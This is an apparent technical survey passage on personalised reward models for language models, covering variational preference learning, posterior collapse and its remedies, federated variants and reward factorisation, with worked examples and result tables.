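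An encoder can also learn which choices are informative, because in training it receives some of a user's choices and the reward model has to predict others. For example, a user who picks the short answer to a broad question may prefer brevity in general, but picking the short answer to a yes-or-no question may predict very little. Logistic regression on fixed components can't make that distinction unless the component gaps already reflect it.

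Finally, an encoder can represent uncertainty about the user by returning a distribution over z. In the running example of detailed and concise answers, a new user who has picked one detailed answer belongs to the group that likes detail with probability 0.93. A single vector doesn't represent the 0.07 probability that the user is not in that group. With a distribution, the system can detect when its uncertainty is too high and ask another question or give a generic response.

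Statisticians call this approach amortised inference, because the optimisation is done once, during training, for all users. But a network that works well on average may be wrong about a particular person, as Bose and colleagues saw in their tests. *VISTA* (2026), a method that infers people's values from a few survey answers, adds some optimisation for each user to correct this. Its encoder returns a distribution over 32 numbers, and 100 gradient steps then refine the mean for each user, with a penalty that keeps it close to the encoder's estimate.

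### The objective of variational preference learning

Poddar and colleagues call their method variational preference learning (VPL). It treats z as an unobserved variable with a prior p(z), the distribution of user vectors before anyone has made a comparison. Write c for a recorded choice between responses A and B. Since nobody knows the user's z, the probability of the choice is an average over all the values z could take:

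p(c | A, B) = ∫ p(c | A, B, z) p(z) dz

The first factor inside the integral is the Bradley-Terry probability under the user-dependent reward. Ideally, training would adjust the reward model to raise the logarithm of the integral for every choice in the data.

In the running example, z is just a group label, so the integral is the short sum 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. In VPL's language experiments, z has 512 or 1,024 dimensions and the reward is a neural network, so the integral has no closed-form solution. A grid with only ten values per dimension would need at least 10⁵¹² points. Random draws from the prior also work poorly, because a single z has to fit all of a user's choices and hardly any random draw does.

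VPL therefore maximises a quantity that is never larger than the logarithm of the integral and is much easier to compute. Let D be a set of labelled pairs from one user, called the context, and let q(z | D) be the distribution that the encoder returns for it. Then

log p(c | A, B) ≥ E[ log p(c | A, B, z) ] − KL( q(z | D) ‖ p(z) )

where the expectation E is over values of z drawn from q. The right-hand side is called the evidence lower bound. The inequality holds for any q, so training can adjust the encoder and the reward model together to push the bound up.

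The expectation measures how well the model predicts the choice. Training samples a z from the encoder's distribution, computes the rewards of both responses for that z, and takes the log probability of the recorded choice. This is the negative of the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Its gradient trains the reward model to make better use of z and the encoder to produce a more useful z.

For that to work, the gradient has to pass through a random draw. The encoder returns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each dimension, and training computes

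z = μ + s × ε

where ε is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. All the randomness is in ε, so z is an ordinary differentiable function of the encoder's two outputs. If μ is 0.8, s is 0.5 and ε happens to be −1.2, then z is 0.2, and raising μ by 0.1 would raise z by 0.1.

The KL term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. When the prior is a standard normal distribution in every dimension, it equals

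KL = ½ Σ (μ² + s² − 1 − log s²)

with one term in the sum per dimension. A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 costs nothing, but it also carries no information about the user. A mean of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5 costs 0.64. The penalty therefore keeps the distribution wide unless a narrower one improves the predictions. In their control experiments, Poddar and colleagues also let training adjust the mean and variance of the prior, which improved performance and stability.

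### How much the penalty should count

At full strength, the penalty can outweigh the benefit of knowing the user. In the running example, knowing a user's group lowers the average loss per comparison by 0.355, from 0.680 to 0.325. If z is just the group, with prior probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a distribution concentrated on the correct group has an average KL penalty of 0.673. The bound above includes the whole penalty for each predicted choice, so a model that ignores the user does better. If one draw of z were used to predict two choices, the gain of 0.710 would just exceed the penalty.

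In practice, developers multiply the penalty by a weight β. Poddar and colleagues varied β between 0 and 1 during training in the control tasks, set it to 0.0001 for the Pets dataset and set it to 0 for UltraFeedback-P. Kim and Kim found that, despite such adjustments, VPL can suffer posterior collapse and revert to a single shared reward.

With β at zero, the prior drops out of the objective, so nothing in the objective rewards a wide distribution. The expected prediction score is highest when q puts all its weight on the best single z. VPL's results on UltraFeedback-P are therefore evidence that an encoder can identify a user type, but they provide little evidence about whether a distribution is better than a single vector, and the distribution's spread isn't a reliable measure of uncertainty.

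Some implementations ignore the spread when they make predictions. The version of VPL in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* sets the variance to zero during evaluation so that repeated runs agree. Ignoring the spread can make predictions slightly overconfident. For the new user who has picked one detailed answer, averaging over both groups gives an 84% chance that they will pick the detailed answer next time, while inserting the mean z of 0.86 into the reward gap of 2.20 × z gives 87%.

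### The network

VPL's encoder takes embeddings as input, because the full text of eight pairs of responses would be very long. A pretrained language model processes each prompt together with one response, and its representation of the last token is used as the embedding. Poddar and colleagues tried two other ways of summarising the text and found that the last token worked best. They computed the embeddings once and kept them fixed.

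The pair encoder, a small two-layer network shared across all pairs, turns each labelled pair into one vector. A self-attention layer then combines these vectors by updating each one with a weighted average of them all. The weights depend on the vectors' contents, so the layer can give more weight to pairs that are more informative about the user. The full encoder outputs the mean and variance of z.

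To score a new response, VPL joins z to the response's embedding and passes the result through another small network, which returns the reward. Training adjusts the language model that embeds the response, rather than keeping it frozen, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small number of trainable weights to a large model.

Joining the two vectors before the last network lets the effect of z depend on the response. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) uses a simpler design for choices between two options. A linear map of z adds a correction to the base model's score for each option. As written, the correction doesn't depend on what the responses say, so it could represent a user who tends to pick the first option, but not one who likes concise answers.

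The encoder also needs varied training examples. Poddar and colleagues made four or eight copies of each labelled comparison and gave each copy a different context, drawn at random from the same user's other choices. They found this essential on larger datasets with more users. Presumably it works because the target stays the same while the context varies, so the encoder has to extract what a user's choices have in common. They also had to train for at least one full pass through the data, which they describe as unusual for reward models.

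### Putting users' rewards on one scale

A policy is the part of an AI system that chooses actions or writes responses. If one policy learns from all users' rewards, differences in scale between those rewards become a problem.

Suppose that three outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 for one user and 2, 1 and 0 for another. Both users rank the outcomes identically, but the first user's rewards span a range five times as wide, so they dominate the training of a shared policy. VPL's remedy, replacing raw rewards with average win probabilities, gives an outcome a the reward

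r′(a, z) = average over b of σ( r(a, z) − r(b, z) )

where b runs over a sample of outcomes from the data. In the example, comparing each outcome with all three (and counting a comparison with itself as 0.5) gives the first user 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, and the second user 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30. The first user's range is now only 1.6 times as wide.

This quantity is again the Borda count, computed for one user instead of a whole population. It preserves that user's ranking because a higher raw reward always means a higher chance of winning. However, it compresses large differences in reward, so an outcome the user would pick 99.9% of the time scores barely higher than one they would pick 99% of the time. The scores also depend on which outcomes are in the sample.

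Poddar and colleagues compared win probabilities with two simpler remedies in a maze task. Win probabilities worked best. Dividing each user's rewards by the largest reward worked reasonably well, but dividing them by their average gave badly biased rewards and failed. In a second task, moving a box with a robot arm, dividing by the largest reward did about as well as win probabilities.

### Conditioning a policy on z

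VPL trains a single policy that takes z as an extra input. The policy trains on recordings of behaviour that contain no rewards. For each recording, the developer draws a z from the prior and uses the reward model to score every step for a user with that vector. The policy learns from these scored recordings which actions earn high rewards under each z. At deployment, the encoder infers z from a new user's labelled pairs, and the policy uses it without further training.

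The policy is trained on vectors drawn from the prior, so if the encoder assigns real users vectors that would rarely be drawn this way, the policy has had little training on similar ones. That may be why a learned prior helped in the control tasks. With β at zero, as on UltraFeedback-P, nothing keeps the encoder's outputs near the prior, so a developer would have to draw the training vectors from somewhere else, such as the encoder's outputs for known users. Poddar and colleagues didn't face this problem, because they didn't train a policy in their language experiments.

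They tested policies in four simulated control tasks with simulated users:

- In Maze-Navigation, a point moves through a maze to the user's preferred goal, which is one of two places (ten in a harder version).
- In Ravens-Manipulation, a robot arm puts a box in one of two places.
- In Habitat-Rearrange, a household robot puts a bowl in one of five places, which each user ranks differently.
- In Habitat-Tidy, the robot sorts kitchen objects either by function or by material, depending on the user.

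VPL had a higher success rate than the shared reward and distributional preference learning in all four tasks. In the maze, the policy trained on a shared reward went to a goal that suited nobody, while VPL performed almost as well as a policy given the true goal. In Habitat-Rearrange, the shared reward ranked the desk first for everyone because most users did. VPL kept a clear advantage when the number of users rose to 100, each with one of the 120 possible rankings of the five places.

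The two Habitat tasks are easier than they sound because the robot's movements are pre-programmed. The system only decides where to put the object, and it picks the location with the highest reward, so these tasks mainly test the reward model. The maze and robot arm tasks are better evidence that a policy can use z over many steps, although each had only two kinds of user in the main test.

### The original results on language data

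The language experiments date from 2024 and used GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, both far weaker than current models. The GPT-2 figures are averages over three training runs, and the Llama 2 figures come from one run. All figures are preference accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Language model | Shared reward | Distributional preference learning | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all comparisons | GPT-2 | 94.92 | 95.00 | 100 |
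| Pets, only where the groups disagree | GPT-2 | 63.27 | 70.62 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | GPT-2 | 49.84 | 49.57 | 74.75 |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types | GPT-2 | 53.48 | 52.92 | 61.49 |
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | Llama 2 | 47.17 | 49.51 | 76.41 |

The gain of 25 percentage points with two user types is large, but the experiment made those types very easy to identify. Poddar and colleagues filtered out every pair on which the two types agreed, so a single answer was enough to tell them apart. The context questions also came from a fixed pool of 100 pairs for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. With two possible answers to each of the 16 pairs, the Llama 2 encoder could have succeeded by memorising 32 labelled pairs. They compare the pool to a survey that a deployed system would give to each new user, and they list the fixed set of questions as a limitation.

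The users weren't new either, because all the types appear in training. The experiment therefore shows that an encoder can recognise a known type from known questions, but not that it can infer a suitable vector for someone with an unfamiliar combination of tastes.

Poddar and colleagues also trained both models on only the user who values honesty, taken from the four-type dataset, to show that the encoder does no harm when there is only one kind of preference. The ordinary reward model reached 77.04% and VPL 77.16%. These results also give a rough idea of how predictable the choices are when the type is known. With two types, VPL was close to that level, so it was probably identifying the type nearly every time. With four types, it was about 16 points below, even though a shared reward could predict more of the choices in that dataset. Part of the gap may come from identification, which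 is harder with four types because some context questions don't separate every pair of types. The other three users may also be less predictable than the one who values honesty.

### Group Preference Optimization

Before VPL, *Group Preference Optimization* (GPO; Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) trained a network to infer preferences in opinion surveys from a few examples. GPO predicts how a group of people will answer a multiple-choice question, given the group's answers to other questions.

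GPO has no separate user vector. Its transformer receives a list of examples from the group, each pairing the embedding of a question and one possible answer with the share of the group that gave that answer. The questions to be predicted, called targets, are in the same list with a zero in place of the share. The network isn't given the order of the list, so shuffling the examples doesn't change the predictions. The examples can attend to one another, while each target can attend only to the examples. Every prediction can therefore use the examples most relevant to it, whereas VPL has to compress them into z without access to the next question.

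In each training step, GPO picks a group, splits its answers at random into examples and targets, and adjusts the network to predict the targets. The number of examples varies from step to step. The objective measures only the accuracy of the predictions, with no prior or penalty. The network can make predictions for an unseen group without any change to its weights.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries, always on groups they had left out of training. With 15 or 20 example questions per group, GPO predicted the distribution of answers better than all the alternatives, with an average alignment score 7.1% above the next best method for the US groups and 8.4% above it for the countries. A reward model trained separately for each group on the same few questions did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to possible overfitting.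 That supports sharing one network across groups, although a separate reward model has far more parameters to fit than a short user vector.

The US groups are a weak test of generalisation, because they divide the same population by income, religion, sex and other attributes. A person in a left-out group also belongs to groups used in training. All groups also answered the same questions, so the training data already included other groups' answers to them.

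GPO was also tested on individuals, with 100 people from each of 15 surveys and 30 answers per person. It trained on 40% of the people. For each of the rest, it received 12 answers and predicted the other 18, and it was again the most accurate method overall. This test used real people's opinions, which VPL's language experiments did not, but choosing a survey answer is much simpler than judging two long responses. Zhao and colleagues left longer responses to future work.

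### Neural-process reward models

Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, combine GPO's style of training with a Bradley-Terry reward. They treat each user's reward function as one draw from a random process that generates reward functions. A neural process is a network trained to predict the rest of such a function from a few observations of it. Their reward model, NP-BTL, computes

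z = h₂( average over j of h₁(chosen response j, rejected response j) )

where h₁ and h₂ are small networks. The average has the same form for one pair or fifty and doesn't depend on their order. A third network takes z and a response and returns the reward. In the version they tested, z is a single vector with no distribution around it, so the model gives up the explicit measure of doubt that VPL aims for.

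Each training step picks a user, draws zero to ten of that user's comparisons as context, and minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on 20 comparisons. Because the context is sometimes empty, the model also learns what to predict for a user with no known comparisons. VPL's test with four user types drew between two and eight context pairs, so Kobalczyk and colleagues, who call NP-BTL a generalisation of VPL, overstate the difference when they describe VPL as limited to a fixed number.

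In the first experiment, NP-BTL's accuracy grows with context. The options are numbers, and two equally common types of user agree about low numbers but have opposite preferences above 0.5, so a shared reward can predict at most about 75% of choices. NP-BTL reached 75.2% with no context, 80.0% with one comparison, 88.2% with three, 93.6% with five and 97.2% with ten.

On UltraFeedback, with one type of user who values helpfulness and another who values honesty, NP-BTL needed ten comparisons to become almost as accurate as separate reward models trained for each type. It did equally well with three types. Kobalczyk and colleagues then gave each simulated user a random mixture of the criteria, and accuracy still rose with more comparisons across the whole range of mixtures. This supports inferring a continuous vector better than VPL's results do, because a model that could only distinguish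 two or three types would fail on users in between.

They also used z to steer a language model directly. In NP-DPO, z sets a scale and an offset for the outputs of each attention layer, and the model is trained with direct preference optimisation. Its implied rewards adapted to the context in much the same way. They call the design a prototype, however, and tested it only on a model with about two billion parameters.

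Their analysis also shows why filtering out agreed pairs matters so much. Suppose that half of users always choose the more helpful response and the other half the more honest one, and that the two qualities have correlation ρ across responses. A pair on which the types disagree reveals the user's type at once. A pair on which they agree reveals nothing, and a guess is then wrong half the time. With normally distributed qualities, the best possible error rate after one comparison is

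¼ + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

The error is zero when ρ is −1 and the types disagree on every pair. It is 25% when the qualities are unrelated (ρ = 0), 37% when ρ is 0.7 and 50% when ρ is 1. In simulations, NP-BTL's error came close to this limit.

More comparisons reduce the error quickly in this idealised case. If a quarter of pairs divide the types, as they do when ρ is 0.7, eight independent comparisons leave an error of about 5%. But the encoder first has to learn from such data which pairs are informative. When Kobalczyk and colleagues trained NP-BTL on UltraFeedback data in which only half of the pairs divided the types, it was much less accurate than when three quarters or all of them did, even on the same test questions. In VPL's experiment with two user types, every pair divided the types, both in training and in the context, which is the most favourable case.

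## Why a reward model can ignore the inferred user vector, and the proposed remedies

When user types disagree on few comparisons, a user's labelled pairs contain little evidence about who the user is. Training can then produce an encoder that returns nearly the same distribution for every user and a reward model that ignores z. Researchers have long known this failure, called posterior collapse, from variational autoencoders, which inspired VPL. Kim and Kim (ICLR 2026) say they are the first to report it in preference learning.

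### How z drops out of the prediction

VPL's reward model receives an embedding of the response's text and a sampled user vector, z. The embedding comes from a pretrained language model, so it is informative from the first training step, while z comes from an encoder that starts untrained and is at first mostly noise. On the full Pets dataset, the text alone predicts about 95% of choices, so z can improve predictions only on the remaining 5% or so.

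Suppose the reward gap on a comparison is a + b × z, where a depends only on the text, z is the inferred user vector (here a single number), and b is the weight on z. While z is mostly noise, it makes the predictions worse, so training lowers b. But the encoder's gradient from prediction errors is multiplied by b, so at b = 0.01 the same error moves the encoder's mean a hundredth as far as at b = 1. The encoder therefore improves very slowly, z stays noisy, and training keeps b small.

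Once b is near zero, only the KL penalty still affects the encoder. In each dimension, a mean of 1 with a variance of 0.5 adds about 0.60 to the penalty. A mean of 0 with a variance of 1 adds nothing, so every user's distribution moves there, whatever pairs the user has labelled. Kim and Kim observed that the encoder's means and variances differed from the prior's early in training and then returned to them. They also found that the reward model's predictions were almost the same whether it used the inferred z or a random draw from the prior.

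The penalty explains where the distributions end up, but it hardly explains why training leads away from a useful z in the first place. Kim and Kim multiplied the penalty by weights between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. Even if all 1,024 dimensions of z had a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, the weighted penalty would be 0.018 at the largest weight and 0.0002 at the smallest. Raising accuracy from 57.1% to 61.6%, as their own method does on four user types, lowers the average loss by about 0.017 if the model's confidence always matches its accuracy. So even with every dimension in use, a useful z would reduce the loss by nearly as much as the penalty adds at the largest weight, and by about ninety times as much as it adds at the smallest.

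Kim and Kim didn't run an experiment that isolates the cause, but their settings suggest that the noisy early signal is the more likely one. They also argue that the text already gives the reward model enough information to do without z. That explanation fits Pets better than UltraFeedback-P with four user types, where a shared reward model predicts only 57% of choices from the text.

### Detecting collapse

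Kim and Kim's swap test takes a user's labelled pairs, exchanges the chosen and rejected response in each one, and runs the encoder again. The texts are the same as before and only the labels differ. If the encoder returns the same distribution, it isn't using the labels and can't have learned what this user prefers. (The same kind of test works for a language model that reads a user's choices in its prompt.)

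The test gave opposite results for two language models on Pets. With Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between the original and swapped distributions fell to zero during training. With Llama-3.2-3B, the means moved apart until one was roughly the negative of the other, while the variances stayed the same. Kim and Kim call this pattern mirroring.

VPL's average accuracy with the larger model was still 75.3%, against 60.7% for a shared reward, so not all of these runs can have collapsed completely. (The shared reward's accuracy is close to the 63.3% that Poddar and colleagues reported for comparisons of dogs with cats, and far from their 94.9% for all animals, so Kim and Kim probably tested only on comparisons that divide the two groups.)

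Their other measure, borrowed from work on variational autoencoders, counts active units. A dimension of z is active if the encoder's mean for it has a variance above 0.005 across the test data. If none of the 1,024 dimensions is active, the encoder gives every user practically the same mean.

With two types of user, VPL had no active units at the smallest penalty weight for either language model. At the middle weight, about 90% of its units were active for both. If a strong penalty were the main cause of collapse, the smallest weight should have left the most units active. (With almost no penalty, however, little fixes the scale of z, so some dimensions might vary in a useful way without reaching the threshold.)

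Active units don't guarantee personalisation either. At the middle weight, VPL with Llama-3.2-3B had 88% active units and an accuracy of 62.4%, against 62.3% for a shared reward. Its encoder evidently produced different vectors for different inputs, but the differences didn't help to predict choices. They may have reflected the topics of the context pairs. An inferred vector can therefore be useless without collapsing, so preference accuracy relative to a shared reward is a more important test than the share of active units.

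### Swap-guided Preference Learning

Kim and Kim's remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), runs the encoder on both the original and the swapped pairs throughout training. On four user types with Llama-3.2-3B, a shared reward reached 57.1% accuracy. VPL reached 57.0%, with no active units at any penalty weight tested, and SPL reached 61.6%, with 82% of units active. With Llama-3.1-8B, the shared reward reached 57.4%, VPL 57.1% and SPL 62.2%. On two user types, SPL beat the shared reward by only about one percentage point with either language model.

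SPL adds a loss that encourages mirroring. Write μ and ℓ for the encoder's mean and log-variance, and μ′ and ℓ′ for the same outputs on the swapped pairs. The extra loss is

½ (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + 0.1 × ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

The loss is zero when the means μ and μ′ point in opposite directions and the log-variances point in the same direction. If the encoder ignores the labels, μ and μ′ are identical and the loss is 1. But the cosine depends only on direction, so two tiny means that point in opposite directions give the same loss as two large ones. That may be why the loss has little effect on its own. When Kim and Kim added it to VPL on four user types, accuracy was 57.6% with the smaller language model and 57.2% with the larger one. With the larger model, there were still no active units.

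SPL also replaces the normal distribution over z with a more flexible one. It draws a starting vector from the encoder's normal distribution and passes it through an inverse autoregressive flow, a chain of invertible steps that can produce distributions with several peaks. Each of SPL's two steps computes

new z = shift(z, d) + scale(z, u) × z

where d and u come from an additional output of the encoder, c, and its swapped counterpart, c′:

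d = ½ (c − c′), u = ½ (c + c′)

If an entry in c is 3 and the matching entry in c′ is −1, the corresponding entries in d and u are 2 and 1. Swapping the labels changes the entry in d to −2 and leaves the one in u at 1. The subtraction removes what the two encodings share, such as the topics of the prompts, so d contains only information that depends on the labels. If the encoder's output didn't depend on the labels, d would be 0.

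An ordinary flow feeds c into both the shift and the scale. Replacing SPL's flow with an ordinary one lowered accuracy on four user types from 61.6% to 59.5% with the smaller language model and from 62.2% to 60.6% with the larger one. Adding an ordinary flow to VPL, without the mirroring loss, gave 58.0% with the smaller model and 58.7% with the larger one. So the split between d and u improves accuracy beyond what a more flexible distribution alone provides.

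Finally, SPL changes how z enters the reward. VPL joins z to the response's embedding, whereas SPL uses z to compute a scale and an offset for each number in the embedding. Kim and Kim call this adaptive latent conditioning and expect z to have more effect when the user's preferences are clear and less when they are uncertain. The reward model receives only a sampled z, without its variance, so any adjustment for uncertainty would have to depend on that vector alone.

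On clean data, adding adaptive conditioning to the other two parts of SPL raised accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. When Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the preference labels, accuracy was 61.4% with adaptive conditioning and 58.1% without it. Removing the mirroring loss as well caused collapse again and lowered accuracy to 56.9%.

The mirroring loss matters more with the smaller language model, where leaving it out lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%. With the larger model, the flow and adaptive conditioning alone reached 62.1%, and the mirroring loss added only 0.1 points. With either model, the complete method lengthened training by less than 2% and needed about 0.4 GB of additional memory.

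### Why the original VPL results were so different

In the original experiments, VPL beat a shared reward by 25 percentage points or more on two user types. Kim and Kim found no meaningful difference on a dataset with the same name. The shared reward's accuracy also rose from about 50% to 62%.

| | Poddar and colleagues | Kim and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | GPT-2; Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3.2 (3B); Llama 3.1 (8B) |
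| Pairs removed | Two types: all pairs without a clear disagreement. Four types: pairs on which all agree, and each type's ties | No removal mentioned |
| Comparisons per user type | About 4,000 with two types, 7,500 with four | 30,839 with two types or four, if types are equally common |
| Context | Up to 8 pairs from a pool of 100 (GPT-2) or 16 (Llama 2) | Up to 8 pairs from a pool of 16 |
| Penalty weight | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
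| Shared reward, two types | 49.84%; 47.17% | 62.25%; 62.59% |
| VPL, two types | 74.75%; 76.41% | 62.37%; 62.66% |
| Shared reward, four types | 53.48% (GPT-2) | 57.07%; 57.40% |
| VPL, four types | 61.49% (GPT-2) | 57.03%; 57.14% |

Filtering is the only plausible explanation for the change in the shared reward. When the two types conflict on every test pair, the shared reward's accuracy is about 50% with any language model. Poddar and colleagues' results in effect confirm this, since their shared reward did no better with Llama 2 than with the much smaller GPT-2. The context can't explain the change either, because a shared reward doesn't use it. For the shared reward to reach 62.25%, at least 24.5% of Kim and Kim's test comparisons must come from pairs on which the two types don't conflict.

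The number of comparisons also suggests that Kim and Kim didn't apply the original filter. That filter keeps a different number of pairs with two types than with four, but their two datasets have exactly the same number per type.

A shared reward should be more than 62% accurate on unfiltered data if the types agree on most pairs. Ties may be one reason the figure is low. If Kim and Kim kept pairs in which a type rates both responses equally, and picked the preferred response arbitrarily, no model could predict those choices.

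The difference in filtering probably also explains much of VPL's fall. When the types agree on many pairs, encoding the user improves predictions less and the encoder gets a weaker training signal, as Kobalczyk and colleagues also found.

The experiments also differ in their language models and penalty weights. Poddar and colleagues used no penalty on this dataset, and Kim and Kim don't report a run without one. VPL had no active units even at Kim and Kim's smallest weight, so removing the penalty might not have helped.

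The original VPL did use its context. When Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of the context labels at test time, VPL still beat the shared reward. When they reversed half, which leaves no information about the user in the labels, VPL's accuracy fell to that of the shared reward. A model that ignored the user vector would have been equally accurate with any labels.

Kim and Kim's experiment is therefore better understood as a harder test than as a failed replication. It suggests that VPL's large gain on two user types depended on removing the pairs on which the two types agree. Measuring how much would require training VPL with the same language model on the data with and without those pairs. SPL's results also don't show how it would perform with those pairs removed.

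### Mirroring when users mostly agree

Reversing all of a user's choices produces a fictitious user who may not resemble any real one. In Pets, the context pairs compare only dogs with cats, so reversing the choices of someone in the dog group gives exactly the cat group's choices. Mirroring is natural in this case, which is where Kim and Kim observed it. Reversing one user's choices also gives the other's in the original two-type version of UltraFeedback-P, because its two users disagree on every remaining pair.

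The assumption that −z represents a user with the opposite preferences to the user at z is much less natural when people agree on most pairs. If a user prefers a clear answer to a garbled one, their fictitious opposite prefers the garbled one. A model with fully mirrored predictions would need the reward gap at −z to be the negative of the gap at z, so it could not represent preferences that everyone shares.

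For instance, suppose the reward gap between the clear answer and the garbled one is 2 + z. Users with z = 1 and z = −1 then prefer the clear answer with probabilities 0.95 and 0.73. If their preferences mirrored each other perfectly, the second probability would be 0.05.

SPL doesn't force the reward model to behave like this. The mirroring loss applies only to the encoder's outputs, and SPL never trains the reward model to predict the reversed choices. The reward model can therefore learn shared preferences as usual, while the fictitious users' vectors occupy a part of the space that isn't needed to represent real users.

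A more serious weakness is that an encoder can satisfy the mirroring loss without distinguishing real users. Suppose two people label the same eight context pairs and agree on six. A simple encoder might represent each pair by its own direction and add or subtract that direction depending on the choice. The cosine between the two people's means would then be (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5, while the cosine between either person's mean and its swapped version would be −1. If the encoder recorded only the six choices on which they agree, their means would be identical, but the mirroring loss would be just as low. The swap test has the same limitation, since it can show that the encoder uses the labels but not that it uses the ones on which people differ.

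Kim and Kim also show mathematically that splitting c into d and u gives a smaller upper bound on the error in mirroring than an ordinary flow does. A smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The argument also assumes that predictions should be mirrored, which is questionable for users with shared preferences.

The assumption seems to help training even where it isn't strictly true. On UltraFeedback-P, SPL's gain is larger with four user types than with two, even though with four types, reversing one type's choices presumably doesn't reproduce those of any other. The assumption may help mainly by making the encoder respond to labels early in training, before the reward model learns to ignore z.

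### Collapse when the data stay on users' devices

In federated learning, each user's device keeps its own data and sends only model updates and summary statistics to a central server. The encoder has particularly little to learn from on each device, which may hold only a few comparisons, all reflecting the same kind of preference. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* argues that the penalty then outweighs the prediction term and causes collapse. Its method, FedVPA-GP, changes the prior used in the penalty.

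Each device's prior becomes a weighted mixture of the distributions inferred on other devices. The device learns its own weights using Gumbel-Softmax, a random but differentiable approximation to picking one item from a list. Under a standard normal prior, a user with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5 has a KL penalty of 0.60. If another device has the same distribution and receives all the weight, the penalty is zero. Users with similar tastes can therefore keep similar distributions that are far from everyone else's.

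A mixture prior doesn't rule out collapse, because the penalty is also zero if all devices have the same distribution. FedVPA-GP therefore adds a loss that separates the devices' distributions. The server sorts the devices' means into groups of equal size and assigns each group a prototype vector. The loss pulls each user's z towards their group's prototype and keeps the prototypes at right angles to one another. But if the early means are uninformative, the groups are arbitrary, and the loss still separates them. Distinct clusters in a plot of z are therefore weak evidence that z captures users' preferences.

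For Qwen-2 0.5B, one of the two language models tested, FedVPA-GP also hides the base model's scores for the two options half of the time during training. The model then has to predict from z alone, so it can't ignore z in those cases. But in the published algorithm, the encoder computes z from the same comparison whose outcome the model predicts. The encoder receives the chosen response before the rejected one, and their representations may still reveal which was option A. The model could then lower its training loss by encoding the answer in z, without learning anything lasting about the user.

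The experiments used HH-RLHF, with helpfulness comparisons on half of the devices and harmlessness comparisons on the other half. GPT-4o judged responses from the trained language models against those from a fixed baseline. The table gives the win rates for Gemma-2B with ten devices. FedBiscuit is an earlier federated method that learns one reward for everyone, and FedVPL is VPL with a standard normal prior.

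| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| FedBiscuit | 51.65% | 82.45% |
| FedVPL | 66.82% | 89.15% |
| FedVPA-GP | 73.21% | 96.34% |

FedVPA-GP kept its lead with 50 and 100 devices. In the paper's ablation tests, the mixture prior and the separating loss each improved on FedVPL, and combining them worked best.

The evidence that FedVPL had collapsed is weaker, consisting of plots in which the two kinds of user overlap, with no count of active units. A fully collapsed model should perform like one with a shared reward, but FedVPL's helpfulness win rate was 15 percentage points higher than FedBiscuit's. Either its z still contained useful information that the plots don't show, or its advantage came from another difference between the methods.

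## Combining encoders or learned starting points with shared reward components

An encoder can learn to ignore a user's choices, and a vector fitted from scratch can overfit when there are only a few of them. Both problems are less severe if the user vector contains only a few numbers, each weighting a reward component that all users share. The method for finding those numbers can then be chosen separately, and the options aren't limited to a long optimisation or an encoder with unconstrained output.

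Lee et al. and Cai et al. both argue for this combination. Lee et al. object that methods such as LoRe estimate each user's weights in isolation. This is only partly fair, because LoRe learns its components from all users. But when LoRe fits a new user's weights, it doesn't use information about which combinations of weights were common among earlier users. That information could help a lot when the new user has made only a few comparisons. An encoder, a learned starting point or the vectors of similar users can each provide it.

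Restricting users to a small shared space also has a drawback, because the model can't represent tastes that aren't a combination of the shared components, no matter how many comparisons a person makes.

### Variational Reward Factorization

Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), by Lee and colleagues, keeps LoRe's weighted sum of K components and its constraint on the weights, but computes the weights with an encoder.

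The encoder processes each labelled pair separately. It takes a language model's representations of the two responses and concatenates their average and their difference (chosen minus rejected). A small network maps the result to a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a variance in each of 64 dimensions. Swapping the labels changes only the sign of the difference, so the input separates what the pair is about from what the user chose. Kim and Kim's method makes a similar separation later in the network.

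VRF then multiplies the distributions from all of a user's pairs. The product of normal distributions is again normal in shape, with

v = 1 / Σ (1/vᵢ), μ = v × Σ (μᵢ/vᵢ)

where μᵢ and vᵢ are the mean and variance from pair i. Suppose that one pair gives a mean of 1.0 with variance 1 and another gives 0.2 with variance 4. The combined variance is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and the combined mean is 0.8 × (1.0 + 0.05) = 0.84. A plain average of the means would be 0.6, but the product gives the first pair four times as much weight.

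The combined variance shrinks with every added pair and doesn't depend on the means. If the second mean had been −5, the variance would still be 0.8, even though the two choices would point in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues describe two PRISM users with ten pairs each, one of whom had more varied preferences and a higher estimated uncertainty. The encoder must have given some of that user's individual pairs larger variances, because disagreement between the pairs can't have caused the difference directly.

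Each reward component has its own normal distribution in the same 64-dimensional space, called a preference basis, whose mean and spread are trainable. VRF compares the user with each basis by the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one distribution must move to become another. For these distributions it is

distance² = ( ‖μ_user − μ_basis‖² + ‖s_user − s_basis‖² ) / 64

where s is the standard deviation. A softmax turns the distances into weights, so closer bases get more: each weight is proportional to exp(−distance² / τ), where the temperature τ sets how sharply weight falls with distance.

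In a one-dimensional example, the user above has mean 0.84 and standard deviation 0.89, and two bases have means of 1 and −1 and standard deviations of 0.5. The squared distances from the user to the bases are 0.18 and 3.54, so with τ = 1 the weights are 0.97 and 0.03.

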